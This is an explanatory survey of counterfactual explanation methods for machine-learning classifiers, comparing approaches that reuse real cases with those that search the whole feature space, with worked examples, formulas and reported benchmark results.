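# Counterfactual explanations built from real cases or from the whole feature space

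## What a counterfactual explanation is and where its new values come from

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to reach another decision. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, give the example of a 39-year-old with an income of $32,000 whose loan application a model rejects. The explanation is that she would have got the loan if her income had been $40,000 and everything else had stayed the same. It concerns only that decision, and she can understand it without knowing how the model works internally.

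Most of the research uses tabular data, in which each person or thing is a row of named features such as income, age and profession. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, contrast the counterfactual with a more traditional answer such as "CreditScore was too low", which gives the applicant a reason but not a way to act on it. They add that the counterfactual's advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

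### One query, two counterfactuals

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, imagine an app that predicts whether a party guest is over the alcohol limit for driving. The guest is an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. Keane and Smyth compare him with two cases from a collection of blood-alcohol records, both under the limit.

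| Feature | The guest | One-feature counterfactual | Four-feature counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Meal | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Alcohol level | Over | Under | Under |

The guest learns from the one-feature counterfactual that time matters, and that he could be under the limit if he stops drinking for half an hour. The four-feature counterfactual is just as true, but he cannot tell from it which of the four differences mattered, and one of them is his gender. Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the query in at most two features. They base this cut-off on experiments on how people learn unfamiliar categories, in which learners preferred items that differed in a single feature. They acknowledge that these experiments did not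 test explanations.

### Notation and properties

The model f is a classifier here, and the query case x is the input whose decision someone wants explained. The features of x are x₁ to xₘ. The target class t is the output the person wants, such as "under" or "loan approved". A counterfactual x′ is a case that the model puts in class t, either an altered version of x or a real case shown in its place.

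Any method for finding x′ must choose which features to change and what new values to give them. In work on counterfactuals, "feature selection" means these choices. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means choosing which inputs to train a model on, but here the model f is already trained and stays fixed.

Researchers broadly agree on what makes a counterfactual good but agree much less on how to measure it. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), who benchmarked 14 methods on 18 datasets in *CEL*, complain that studies still define the same metrics differently.

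Validity means that the model does assign the counterfactual to the target class, f(x′) = t. Where there are more than two classes, some researchers accept any change of class, which is an easier test. Coverage is the share of query cases for which a method finds an acceptable counterfactual:

coverage = (queries with an acceptable x′) / (all queries)

A method that returns nothing for difficult queries can have perfect validity and poor coverage. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a well-known method and got valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushroom records (46%) and 25 of 60 heart-disease records.

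Sparsity is about how few features change, and the usual measure is a plain count:

sparsity(x, x′) = the number of features i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

So the counterfactuals in the table score 1 and 4, and lower is better. A count is crude, though. As Brughmans and colleagues point out, it treats a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise as equal. Proximity, the smallness of the total change under a chosen distance d(x, x′), makes up for this. The distance has to put hours, units and meals on one scale, and Brughmans and colleagues do so feature by feature:

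d(x, x′) = Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ for a number, and dᵢ = 0 (same) or 1 (different) for a category

In the alcohol example, gender and meal each add 1 to the distance, so the four-feature counterfactual is more than 2 away from the guest. The recorded durations span at least two hours, so the one-feature counterfactual is at most 0.25 away.

Plausibility is how well the counterfactual, taken as a whole, fits the real data. Advice to wait until one is 140 years old fails on a single value, but a row can also fail when each value is ordinary and only the combination is odd. Brughmans and colleagues say that nobody can measure plausibility directly, so researchers use stand-ins. Liedeker and colleagues take the average distance from x′ to its k nearest training cases z₁ to zₖ:

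closeness(x′) = (1/k) Σⱼ d(x′, zⱼ)

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, instead require a minimum density among cases of the target class, p(x′ | t) ≥ δ. A counterfactual can be close to the training data without meeting this requirement. For example, one surrounded by refused applicants may look nothing like the people who got loans.

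A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only features the person can alter, in directions open to them. If A is the set of such features, then every i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ must belong to A. The four-feature counterfactual is not actionable because it changes gender. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, adds that such a counterfactual can still be useful to someone else, since a loan decision that changes when a protected feature changes is evidence of bias in the model.

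Feasibility is the stronger requirement that the person could actually get from x to x′. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes*, a paper from 2024, treats it as the existence of a path between the two points. For instance, a person who earns a master's degree also gets older, so a counterfactual that adds the degree but keeps the same age is infeasible. Feasibility has no standard formula, and the meaning of the term varies. Guidotti records it as another name for both plausibility and actionability, while Verma and colleagues use it for respecting causal relations between features.

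Diversity applies when a method returns several counterfactuals for one query, and it is the extent to which they differ from each other:

diversity = the average of d(x′, x″) over all pairs x′, x″ in the set

Three counterfactuals with incomes of $14,800, $15,000 and $15,100 give an applicant no real choice. Guidotti would rather suggest a higher income, a car or the repayment of other debts. Finally, an explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model has learned and not only what the data look like. Validity is a weak check on faithfulness because it confirms the model's output at a single point and reveals little about which features the model relies on in general.

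These properties conflict. Verma and colleagues draw a query with two routes across the decision boundary, the border between the regions that the model assigns to different classes. The shorter route ends outside the region where real data lie, and the longer one stays inside it. A method that minimizes only the size of the change will take the shorter route, so the source of the new values matters.

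### Real values and invented values

Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, divide methods by where these values come from. Endogenous counterfactuals use feature values that occur in real cases, while exogenous ones may use values that don't, such as interpolated ones. Their example of what can go wrong is the advice that a house needs 2.32 bedrooms to sell for a higher price. Rounding would fix that value, but an unrealistic combination of values is harder to fix.

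Papers use "endogenous" in slightly different ways. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023) reserves it for counterfactuals that a method finds ready-made in a dataset, as opposed to synthetic ones. Smyth and Keane call the ready-made kind "native" and use "endogenous" for new rows assembled from real values. Guidotti's definition covers both kinds and is the most useful, because both take their values from the same dataset. A case-based method takes every new value from real cases. A full-space method may give a feature any value in its range, whether or not a real case has it. Most of the methods in Guidotti's survey are full-space.

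The case-based idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution. Such a system can justify an answer by showing the past case. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, warned that simply supplying the nearest case has shortcomings, and that a system should select cases for their usefulness as explanations. For a counterfactual, the useful case is one with a different outcome. The nearest unlike neighbour is the real case closest to the query that belongs to a different class:

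NUN(x) = the real case z with the smallest d(x, z) such that class(z) ≠ class(x)

In *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, Dasarathy (1995) used the concept to measure how much confidence to place in a classifier's decision, rather than to explain it. Keane and Smyth found few papers on case-based reasoning that had seriously considered it for explanation. The formula doesn't specify whether "class" means the recorded outcome or the model's prediction. Validity depends only on the prediction, but Brughmans and colleagues also require the recorded outcome to match it, so that a case the model misclassifies is never used as the example.

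Methods differ in how much of a counterfactual they copy from real cases and how much they invent. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for examining models, shows the nearest training case that the model classifies differently, without changing it, so both the values and their combination are real. However, even the nearest approved applicant may differ from the query in most features, and Keane and Smyth found that real cases with at most two feature differences are rare in most datasets.

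Other methods copy some values into the query from a real case in the target class, called the donor case. Brughmans and colleagues' NICE algorithm copies values from the nearest unlike neighbour one feature at a time until the model's decision changes. Keane and Smyth decide what to copy by using stored pairs of real cases as patterns. Suppose the donor is the case in the table that differs from the query in four features. A method could copy only its duration of three hours and leave the guest male, on an empty stomach and at six units. An hour and a half was already enough to change the decision, so three hours should be too, and the new row differs from the query in only one feature. Every value in that row is real, although there may be no real person with that combination of values.

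Some methods move further from the data by fitting a statistical model to real cases and taking new values from the model. Verma and colleagues describe some that sample from a neural network trained to generate realistic rows. Wielopolski and colleagues train a network that gives the density of any row within a class, then adjust the query step by step until it reaches the target class and its density passes a threshold. The resulting values may not appear in any real case, so the method is full-space, but the real cases of the target class still constrain the result as a whole.

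A free search can use values from anywhere in the feature space, not only those found in real cases. The best-known version, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, minimises a loss that weighs the distance from the query against the gap between the model's output and the desired one. Growing Spheres, another free search, looks around the query for the smallest change that alters the prediction, without relying on existing data.

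Some methods can use both values that occur in the data and values that don't. SEDC replaces a feature's value with that feature's most common value in the data or with its mean, which may not match any real case. For example, the mean number of bedrooms in a list of houses could be 2.32.

### Access to the model and to the data

Verma and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model: its complete internals, its gradients (how the output responds to small changes in each feature), or only its predictions. The case-based methods described above need only predictions, since they propose a row and check its predicted class. They therefore work with ensembles of decision trees, which have no usable gradients. Brughmans and colleagues say these ensembles are often among the best models for tabular data. Some full-space methods also need only predictions, but most of those that Verma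 and colleagues reviewed use gradients, and those that use a mathematical solver need the complete internals.

Case-based methods depend more heavily on reference data. Guidotti holds that both kinds of method always need some, which seems slightly too strong given Growing Spheres, but the amounts differ greatly. The distance that Wachter and colleagues use needs one figure for the spread of each feature. A density model needs the records only during training, while a case-based method needs them each time it explains a decision, and its explanations can only be as good as those records. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals for time series, warns that case-based methods may do worse where the dataset has few suitable neighbours, and that they can favour common patterns and miss rare but valid alternatives.

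Using real cases also raises privacy concerns. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) object that data-driven methods require the entire training set, which compromises privacy, security and secrecy. Brughmans and colleagues say one advantage of counterfactuals is that a company can explain a decision without disclosing private data. That claim is hard to maintain for a method that shows real cases unchanged, because a bank using it would give a refused applicant another customer's record. Copying one or two values from the record discloses much less, though the bank still has to keep the record.

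## Searching the whole feature space

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell search for a counterfactual in much the same way as a model is trained. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit a fixed set of data, whereas their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a chosen target. The new input values don't have to occur in a real case.

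### Wachter's loss

Let f(x′) be the model's numerical score, before anyone turns it into a class, and let y′ be the score the person wants. The search looks for the x′ with the smallest loss:

loss(x′) = λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is zero when the score equals the target, and the second penalizes distance from the query. The weight λ sets their relative importance. In one of the paper's experiments, a small neural network predicted first-year law school grades from race, entrance-exam score and earlier grade average, with 0 as the average grade. The network predicted −0.19 for one student, and the question was what would have had to differ for the prediction to be 0.

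The squared gap for this student is 0.19², or about 0.036. If λ is 1, leaving the query unchanged costs 0.036, so a counterfactual more than 0.036 away can't be the minimum, and the search barely moves. If λ is 1,000, leaving it unchanged costs 36, and much larger changes become worthwhile. The procedure therefore raises λ in stages:

1. Start from random values for x′ and a small λ.
2. Adjust x′ to reduce the loss.
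3. If the score is still too far from y′, increase λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat from other random starting values and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck in a local minimum.

Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and found that the choice of optimiser mattered little. SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs) Methods & Discussion*, instead suggest Nelder–Mead, which needs only the model's outputs. According to the slides, there is also no principled way to set λ.

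The usual distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ, where MADᵢ = the median of |v − medianᵢ| over the recorded values v of feature i

Suppose five applicants earn $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $200,000. The median is $30,000, the deviations from it are $10,000, $5,000, $0, $5,000 and $170,000, and the median of those deviations, the MAD, is $5,000. A $5,000 raise therefore counts as a distance of 1. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about $69,000, almost entirely because of the one rich applicant, and dividing by it would reduce the distance to about 0.07. However, if more than half the records share one value, as often happens with capital gains of zero, the MAD is 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

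Adding up absolute changes also tends to keep the number of changed features small. Changing one feature by 2 units gives a distance of 2, and so does changing two features by 1 unit each. Under straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the second option gives only 1.41, so the search tends to spread small changes over many features. When Wachter and colleagues used absolute changes on diabetes records, they got short counterfactuals, such as a serum insulin level of 154.3 for a risk score of 0.51, close to the target of 0.5.

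### Diversity, random shells and competing objectives

Wachter's method returns one counterfactual per run. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together and rewards the set for being spread out:

loss = (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

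The determinant det(K) measures diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are 1 apart and 0.94 if they are 3 apart. Most of the increase comes at small distances, and beyond those the distance term keeps both counterfactuals near the query.

DiCE also replaces the squared gap with a hinge loss, called yloss, which falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, usually 0.5. A loan applicant only needs a score above the threshold, and pushing it towards 1 makes the advice harder to follow for no benefit. For categorical features, DiCE uses the same 0-or-1 distance as Brughmans and colleagues. Users can also weight features, rule some out or set limits, such as an income of at most $200,000. The original version runs gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps, so the model has to be differentiable.

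Growing Spheres searches by random sampling, without a loss function. It samples points in a ball around the query and checks the model's class for each. If any point has a different class from the query, the algorithm shrinks the ball until none does. It then samples in successive shells, each just outside the last, until it finds a point with a different class. Finally, it resets that point's features to the query's values where this keeps the new class, so that the counterfactual changes fewer features. The default is 2,000 points per shell, according to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026). The algorithm needs the model's predictions but no gradients or stored cases. However, 2,000 points cover very little of a shell in a space with dozens of features.

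In 2020 Dandl and colleagues proposed a multi-objective method that keeps the goals separate instead of combining them into one number. It scores each candidate on how close its prediction is to the target, its distance from the query, the number of changed features and its distance from the training data. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines a population of candidates and keeps those that no other candidate beats on every score. The user doesn't have to choose λ, and the method handles categorical features without special difficulty. SLDS LMU gives the example of a credit applicant whose probability of being a good risk was 0.34. After 200 rounds the method had found 69 valid counterfactuals, and someone then has to choose which to show the applicant. All 69 changed the duration of the loan, and many also changed the amount.

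### What a free search can do

A bank with a new product may have a working model but be unable or unwilling to keep many records. Wachter's method and Growing Spheres could still explain the model's decisions.

A free search can also find smaller changes. Every case-based counterfactual is a point in the full feature space, so the closest counterfactual in the full space can't be farther away than the closest case-based one. In the alcohol example, the nearest helpful record had a duration of an hour and a half. The model's boundary might be at an hour and ten minutes, but a method limited to recorded durations couldn't find it. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records, Wielopolski and colleagues measured an average distance of 2.84 for a case-based method and 0.74 for Wachter's.

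This argument assumes that the search finds the minimum. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) points out that gradient methods can't guarantee this. It instead proposes translating the model, the distance and any constraints into logical formulas and giving them to a solver, a program that can prove whether any input satisfies them all.

The closest counterfactual also reveals something about the model, because it lies right at the decision boundary. Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which copies the label of the nearest example, on DiCE's counterfactuals. The classifier predicted the original model's decisions near the query about as accurately as LIME, a well-known method that fits a linear approximation to the model in that region. Some of the counterfactuals changed race or gender, and an auditor looking for bias cares little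 whether such a counterfactual resembles a real person.

### Impossible values and unsupported regions

Searching the whole feature space can produce impossible values, as it did in Wachter and colleagues' first run on the law school data. Race was coded as either 0 or 1, but the counterfactual for the student with the −0.19 prediction had a race of −0.65, and another student's had a race of 2.02. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, then taking the closer result. That works for one binary feature, but ten would require 1,024 runs.

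With race fixed, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 4.4, above the usual American maximum of 4.0. This happened because Wachter and colleagues first used unscaled Euclidean distance. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation and kept the model the same, the advice became an exam score of 33.0 instead of 30.5, with the grade average unchanged.

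Limiting each feature to its observed range removes out-of-range values like 4.4 but not odd combinations, such as a higher degree with a lower age. Mothilal and colleagues remove such combinations afterwards with a causal filter.

Minimizing the loss can also produce an adversarial perturbation rather than an explanation. In image recognition, this is a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a model assign a picture to another class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding the closest counterfactual. They suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, where the model's output means little.

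In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and the three other designers of Growing Spheres measured how often this happens with tabular data. They call a counterfactual justified if an unbroken path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class, and the model assigns every point on the path to that class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket that the model assigns to the class even though the pocket contains no correctly classified training case. They give the example of a physician who receives an explanation based on no existing medical case, which they consider useless and possibly dangerous.

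To look for pockets around a query, they drew a ball around it that reached the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They sampled many points inside the ball and kept those that the model put in that class. Then they linked neighbouring points into clusters and checked whether each cluster connected to a real case, extending the search outwards where necessary. They used a random forest of 200 trees, and added a support vector classifier as a second model for the Boston housing data.

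They then ran three full-space methods, HCLS, LORE and Growing Spheres, on only the queries where at least 25% of the sampled points were unjustified. HCLS searches for the point with the most confident prediction within a maximum distance, and LORE is designed to change as few features as possible.

| Dataset and model | Queries with a pocket nearby | Average share of points unjustified | HCLS: justified | Growing Spheres: justified | LORE: justified |
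|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Pockets were common, but the methods' counterfactuals landed in them less often than the paper's title might suggest. On the recidivism data, where the risk was highest, at least 94% of the counterfactuals were justified, even though the test used only the queries most at risk. The worst results were on iris, a small set of flower measurements where the average risk was close to zero, so very few flowers can have qualified for the second test. Still, a bank that explains thousands of decisions would give some applicants advice based on a quirk of the model, and none of the three methods would flag it.

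Justification is also a fairly weak requirement, because it rules out counterfactuals in isolated pockets but not all implausible ones. Logistic regression divides the space with a single straight boundary, so it has no such pockets, and Laugel and colleagues confirm that its risk is zero by design. Yet a counterfactual loan applicant aged 140 on the approved side of that boundary would count as justified.

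Laugel and colleagues concluded that explanations still seem to need the training cases. The nearest correctly classified case from the other class is always justified, because it is a real case.

### Keeping the search near the data

Other methods keep the free search and add a term that penalises implausible results. The Contrastive Explanation Method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a row into a short code and then reconstructs it. The network learns from real rows, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the row is unusual. A later method guided by prototypes averages the codes of the nearest cases in the target class and pulls the counterfactual towards that average. DACE penalises rows that an outlier test flags as isolated.

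Some methods search among the codes and decode the result into a row. Variational autoencoders suit this because their training makes nearby codes decode to similar rows. One such method also builds known causal relations into the network. A more recent design, the label-conditional Gaussian mixture autoencoder, gives each class its own clusters of codes, so a search can move toward a cluster of the target class. Other methods draw new rows directly from a model fitted to the target class.

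PPCEF, the method of Wielopolski and colleagues, puts the density requirement, p(x′ | t) ≥ δ, directly into the loss. Artelt and Hammer had already searched for the closest counterfactual that meets it. They described each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and solved a separate optimisation for each cluster. This required them to fix the number of clusters in advance, and in Wielopolski and colleagues' tests it returned nothing on HELOC, which has 23 features. PPCEF turns both requirements into penalties:

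loss(x′) = d(x, x′) + λ · (ℓᵥ + ℓₚ)

ℓᵥ = max(0.5 + ε − P(t | x′), 0)

ℓₚ = max(δ − p(x′ | t), 0)

Here P(t | x′) is the model's probability for the target class, and ε is a small safety margin. The validity penalty ℓᵥ is zero once that probability exceeds 0.5 by ε, and the plausibility penalty ℓₚ is zero once the density reaches δ. When both are zero, only the distance remains to be minimized, so nothing pushes the search deeper into the target class. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced ℓᵥ with cross-entropy, a standard training loss that keeps rewarding higher confidence, the average distance on HELOC rose from 0.85 to 1.91.

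The density comes from a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions g₁ to g_K that turns a simple bell-shaped distribution into the distribution of the real data. To find the density of a row, the flow runs backwards to the corresponding point z in the simple distribution, looks up the density there and corrects for how much the functions stretch the space:

log p(x′ | t) = log p(z) − Σₖ log |det(∂gₖ / ∂zₖ₋₁)|

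With one feature and a single function that doubles every value, the correction is log 2, because the same probability now covers twice the length. Training adjusts the flow to make the real cases of each class as probable as possible. The flow then stays fixed while gradient descent moves x′ from the query until both penalties vanish. This requires a large enough weight λ. On a two-feature test dataset, 46% of the counterfactuals were valid with λ = 1, and all were valid with λ = 100.

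On HELOC with a logistic regression model, all of PPCEF's counterfactuals met the density threshold, compared with 29% for the prototype method. However, the prototype method's counterfactuals were about a third as far from the query. The threshold is also an odd standard for plausibility, because Wielopolski and colleagues set δ at the median density of the training data, so about half of all real cases would fail it. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a row's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and a normal row scores about 1. The case-based method scored 1.10 on HELOC, while PPCEF's average was in the tens of millions. Most of the other full-space methods had scores similar to PPCEF's. A few extreme rows can dominate an average like this, but a row can evidently meet the flow's density threshold and still look isolated by another measure.

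PPCEF can be used in fewer cases than Growing Spheres because it needs gradients and enough records to train the flow. All seven datasets in the tests were purely numerical, so the tests don't show how well it handles categorical features.

### Provably minimal changes

Free search can also change features unnecessarily, a problem that formal methods address. Ignatiev and colleagues begin with every feature free to change and go through them one at a time. For each feature, a solver checks whether the prediction could still change if that feature kept its original value. If so, the feature stays fixed from then on. The features still free at the end form a minimal set, because fixing any one of them too would make a different prediction impossible, though a different set might have fewer features.

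The solver also supplies a counterfactual and identifies which unchanged features must stay fixed. The other unchanged features can take any value without affecting the new prediction. For example, a model with three yes/no features might predict yes if the first two are both yes, or if the third is. For a query of yes, no, no, one explanation is to change the second feature to yes and keep the first at yes. The third then makes no difference. The new prediction is therefore guaranteed for a whole region of inputs, whereas the other methods check only one point.

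Ignatiev and colleagues compared these minimal sets with the results of three full-space methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. They used small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees built with XGBoost, a popular program for tabular data. The formal method finished every query, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks.

| Model | Full-space method | Valid results | Average features changed | Formal method, same queries | Average seconds |
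|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 2.0 | 41.1 |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 27.6 |
| Networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

DiCE came close to the formal method and changed fewer features than it did in 13% of the tree queries and 20% of the network queries. Wachter's method usually changed most of the features, but it minimises the size of the change, not the number of features changed, so Ignatiev and colleagues caution against reading the results as a general ranking. The set-up for the trees also put Wachter's method at a disadvantage, because the target probability was 1, far more than is needed to cross the boundary, and the search started from a random real row of the target class, where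 nearly every feature may already differ from the query. The comparison used a version of DiCE that samples at random and then makes the result sparser, so it didn't test DiCE's gradient search or diversity term.

For the tree models, Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features, counting those that the trees don't distinguish as one. This took more than five minutes for 428 of the queries. For the rest, the median query had 19 equally sparse counterfactuals, and one had 17,697. Sparsity alone therefore leaves many counterfactuals to choose from, and the comparison didn't measure which of them resembled real cases.

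## Reusing pairs of real cases as patterns

Real cases that differ from a query in at most two features, and so count as good counterfactuals, are rare. Keane and Smyth measured how rare in 20 datasets that researchers in case-based reasoning commonly use. They compared cases from different classes and counted the features on which each pair differed. In 19 of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in at most two features. Some of the results were:

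| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs compared | Differ in at most 2 features | Differ in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 19 million | 1.5% | 23% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 7,500 | 0.3% | 8.8% |
| Votes | 435 | 17 | 44,800 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 15.6 million | 0% | 0% |
| German credit | 914 | 20 | 177,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 10,800 | 0% | 0% |

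Keane and Smyth treated two values as the same only if they were identical, which lowers the number of good pairs when features are continuous. Applicants who earn $40,000 and $40,050 differ in income by this standard, and two sonar readings will almost never agree exactly on 58 of 60 measurements. A tolerance helps, but when Keane and Smyth treated values within 1% of each other as equal, the share of good pairs typically stayed very low.

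The share of cases with a good counterfactual can be higher than the share of good pairs, because each case belongs to many pairs and needs only one good partner. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of the 19 million pairs qualified, which is 285,000 pairs, or about thirty times the number of cases. In the abalone data, almost no pairs qualified under exact matching, but with a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of the cases had a good counterfactual. With a similar tolerance, only 4% of the cases in a set of liver records had one.

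Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, counted cases instead of pairs. They used a tolerance of 20% of a feature's standard deviation and looked for partners with at least one categorical difference. In a dataset on contraceptive choice, 74% of cases had such a partner that differed in exactly two features, compared with 27% in a blood-alcohol dataset and none in the other five datasets. Those five have 13 to 28 features, while the contraceptive data have nine and the blood-alcohol data five. Each extra feature is another way for two cases to differ, which probably explains much of the gap.

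### From a stored pair to a new counterfactual

Keane and Smyth's solution is to reuse the few good pairs as patterns for other queries. Case-based reasoning already had a similar technique for numerical predictions, which compares pairs of cases to learn how a difference in the problem changes the answer. Keane and Smyth call a good pair an explanation case:

(c, c′) is an explanation case if class(c) ≠ class(c′) and c and c′ differ in at most two features

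The features on which the pair differs are its difference features, and the rest are its match features. Either case can play the part of the query, so each pair gives two explanation cases. For a new query p, the method works as follows:

1. Find the explanation case (x, x′) whose x has the same class as p and is most similar to it.
2. Build a new case p′ that takes p's values on the match features and x′'s values on the difference features.
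3. Ask the model for the class of p′. If it differs from the class of p, then p′ is the counterfactual.
4. If it doesn't, go through the other real cases in x′'s class, starting with the nearest to p. Copy each one's values for the difference features into p′ until the model's class changes. If no case works, the method returns nothing.

Suppose the blood-alcohol collection contains two 80 kg men who both drank six units on an empty stomach. One drank them in an hour and was over the limit, and the other took an hour and a half and was under it. A new guest weighs 75 kg and has drunk 6.5 units in an hour.

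| Case | Weight | Duration | Gender | Meal | Units | Alcohol level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored x | 80 kg | 1 hour | Male | Empty | 6 | Over |
| Stored x′ | 80 kg | 1.5 hours | Male | Empty | 6 | Under |
| New guest p | 75 kg | 1 hour | Male | Empty | 6.5 | Over |
| First attempt | 75 kg | 1.5 hours | Male | Empty | 6.5 | Over |
| Neighbour | 74 kg | 2 hours | Male | Full | 5 | Under |
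| Second attempt | 75 kg | 2 hours | Male | Empty | 6.5 | Under |

The two cases in the stored pair differ only in duration, so the method copies the hour and a half to the new guest's case. The new guest is lighter and has drunk more, and in this example the model still predicts that he is over the limit. The method then takes the duration of two hours from the nearest case under the limit, and the prediction changes. The neighbour itself would have been a poor explanation because it differs from the guest in four features, while the new case differs only in duration.

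Keane and Smyth regard the choice of features as the stored pair's main contribution. K, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactuals as Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, take only the difference features from a stored pair and then search along them for values at the model's decision boundary. The resulting counterfactual can be closer to the query, but its values need not occur in any real case.

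### Coverage and distance on five datasets

Keane and Smyth use the term explanatory competence for coverage with a limit of two changed features. They modelled it on predictive competence, an older measure of how many problems a collection of cases can solve, and used it to score both the real cases and the counterfactuals their method generates. In each of ten rounds, they set aside 10% of the cases as queries and built the explanation cases from the rest, with a tolerance of 1–2%. They also calculated a relative distance by dividing the average distance between the queries and their new counterfactuals by the average distance within the good pairs already in the data. A value below 1 means the new counterfactuals are, on average, closer to their queries than real ones are.

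| Source of the counterfactual | Average coverage | Average relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases, unchanged | about 11% | 1 |
| Nearest explanation case (steps 1–3) | just over 40% | about 1.2 |
| With values from further cases (step 4) | just under 94% | about 1.1 |

In a set of 6,400 wines, only 6% of cases had good counterfactuals. Using the set's 559 explanation cases raised coverage to almost 90%. The liver data had the worst relative distance, 1.55 after the first three steps. Running step 4 even when the first attempt had succeeded, and keeping the closer result, brought the relative distance below 1 on all five datasets.

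More than half of the final coverage came from step 4. The nearest pair alone gave a working counterfactual for well under half of the queries. For the others, the pair still helped choose the features, but the method had to try values from other cases, possibly from every case in the class. The test for success was also lenient, because a change to any of the other six wine classes counted, whether or not it was the class someone wanted.

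### Using several pairs

When Smyth and Keane extended the method, they described other drawbacks of relying on one pair. If the nearest pair differs in gender, the method can only suggest changing gender, even if the next-nearest pair differs in something the person can change. The nearest pair also doesn't always produce the nearest counterfactual, because a pair farther away may have a value closer to the query's own.

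The extended method retrieves the k nearest explanation cases instead of one. For each, it builds one candidate with the values of x′ and others with the values of real cases near x′ in the same class. If it tries m sets of values per pair, it builds up to k × m candidates. The original method looked for extra values in cases near the query, so the two versions may try different cases.

The extension also has a stricter test for success, since the model must assign the candidate to the class of x′, not just any class other than the query's.

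Smyth and Keane tested values of k from 1 to 100 on ten datasets, using a gradient-boosted classifier (an ensemble of small decision trees). With a large enough k, the method covered more than 80% of the queries on every dataset, and its average coverage was nearly double that of the single-pair method with its neighbour step. The average relative distance was about a third of the single-pair method's distance without that step. Values of k between 10 and 20 worked well on all ten datasets. Allowing three changed features instead of two gave similar results.

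They also measured the share of a dataset's features that appeared among the changes. This share roughly tripled on average but still varied widely between datasets. The abalone counterfactuals used over 80% of the features, but the credit counterfactuals used only 25–30%, so many applicants would get advice about the same few features.

Some improvement was inevitable because, for any one query, adding candidates can't reduce coverage or make the closest counterfactual farther away. The experiment mainly shows how large the gains are. The doubling of coverage suggests that the single-pair method reached only about half of the queries here, compared with 94% in the earlier experiment. The stricter test, the different datasets and a cap on the number of stored pairs may all have contributed to the difference. K and colleagues got even lower coverage when they reimplemented the original method.

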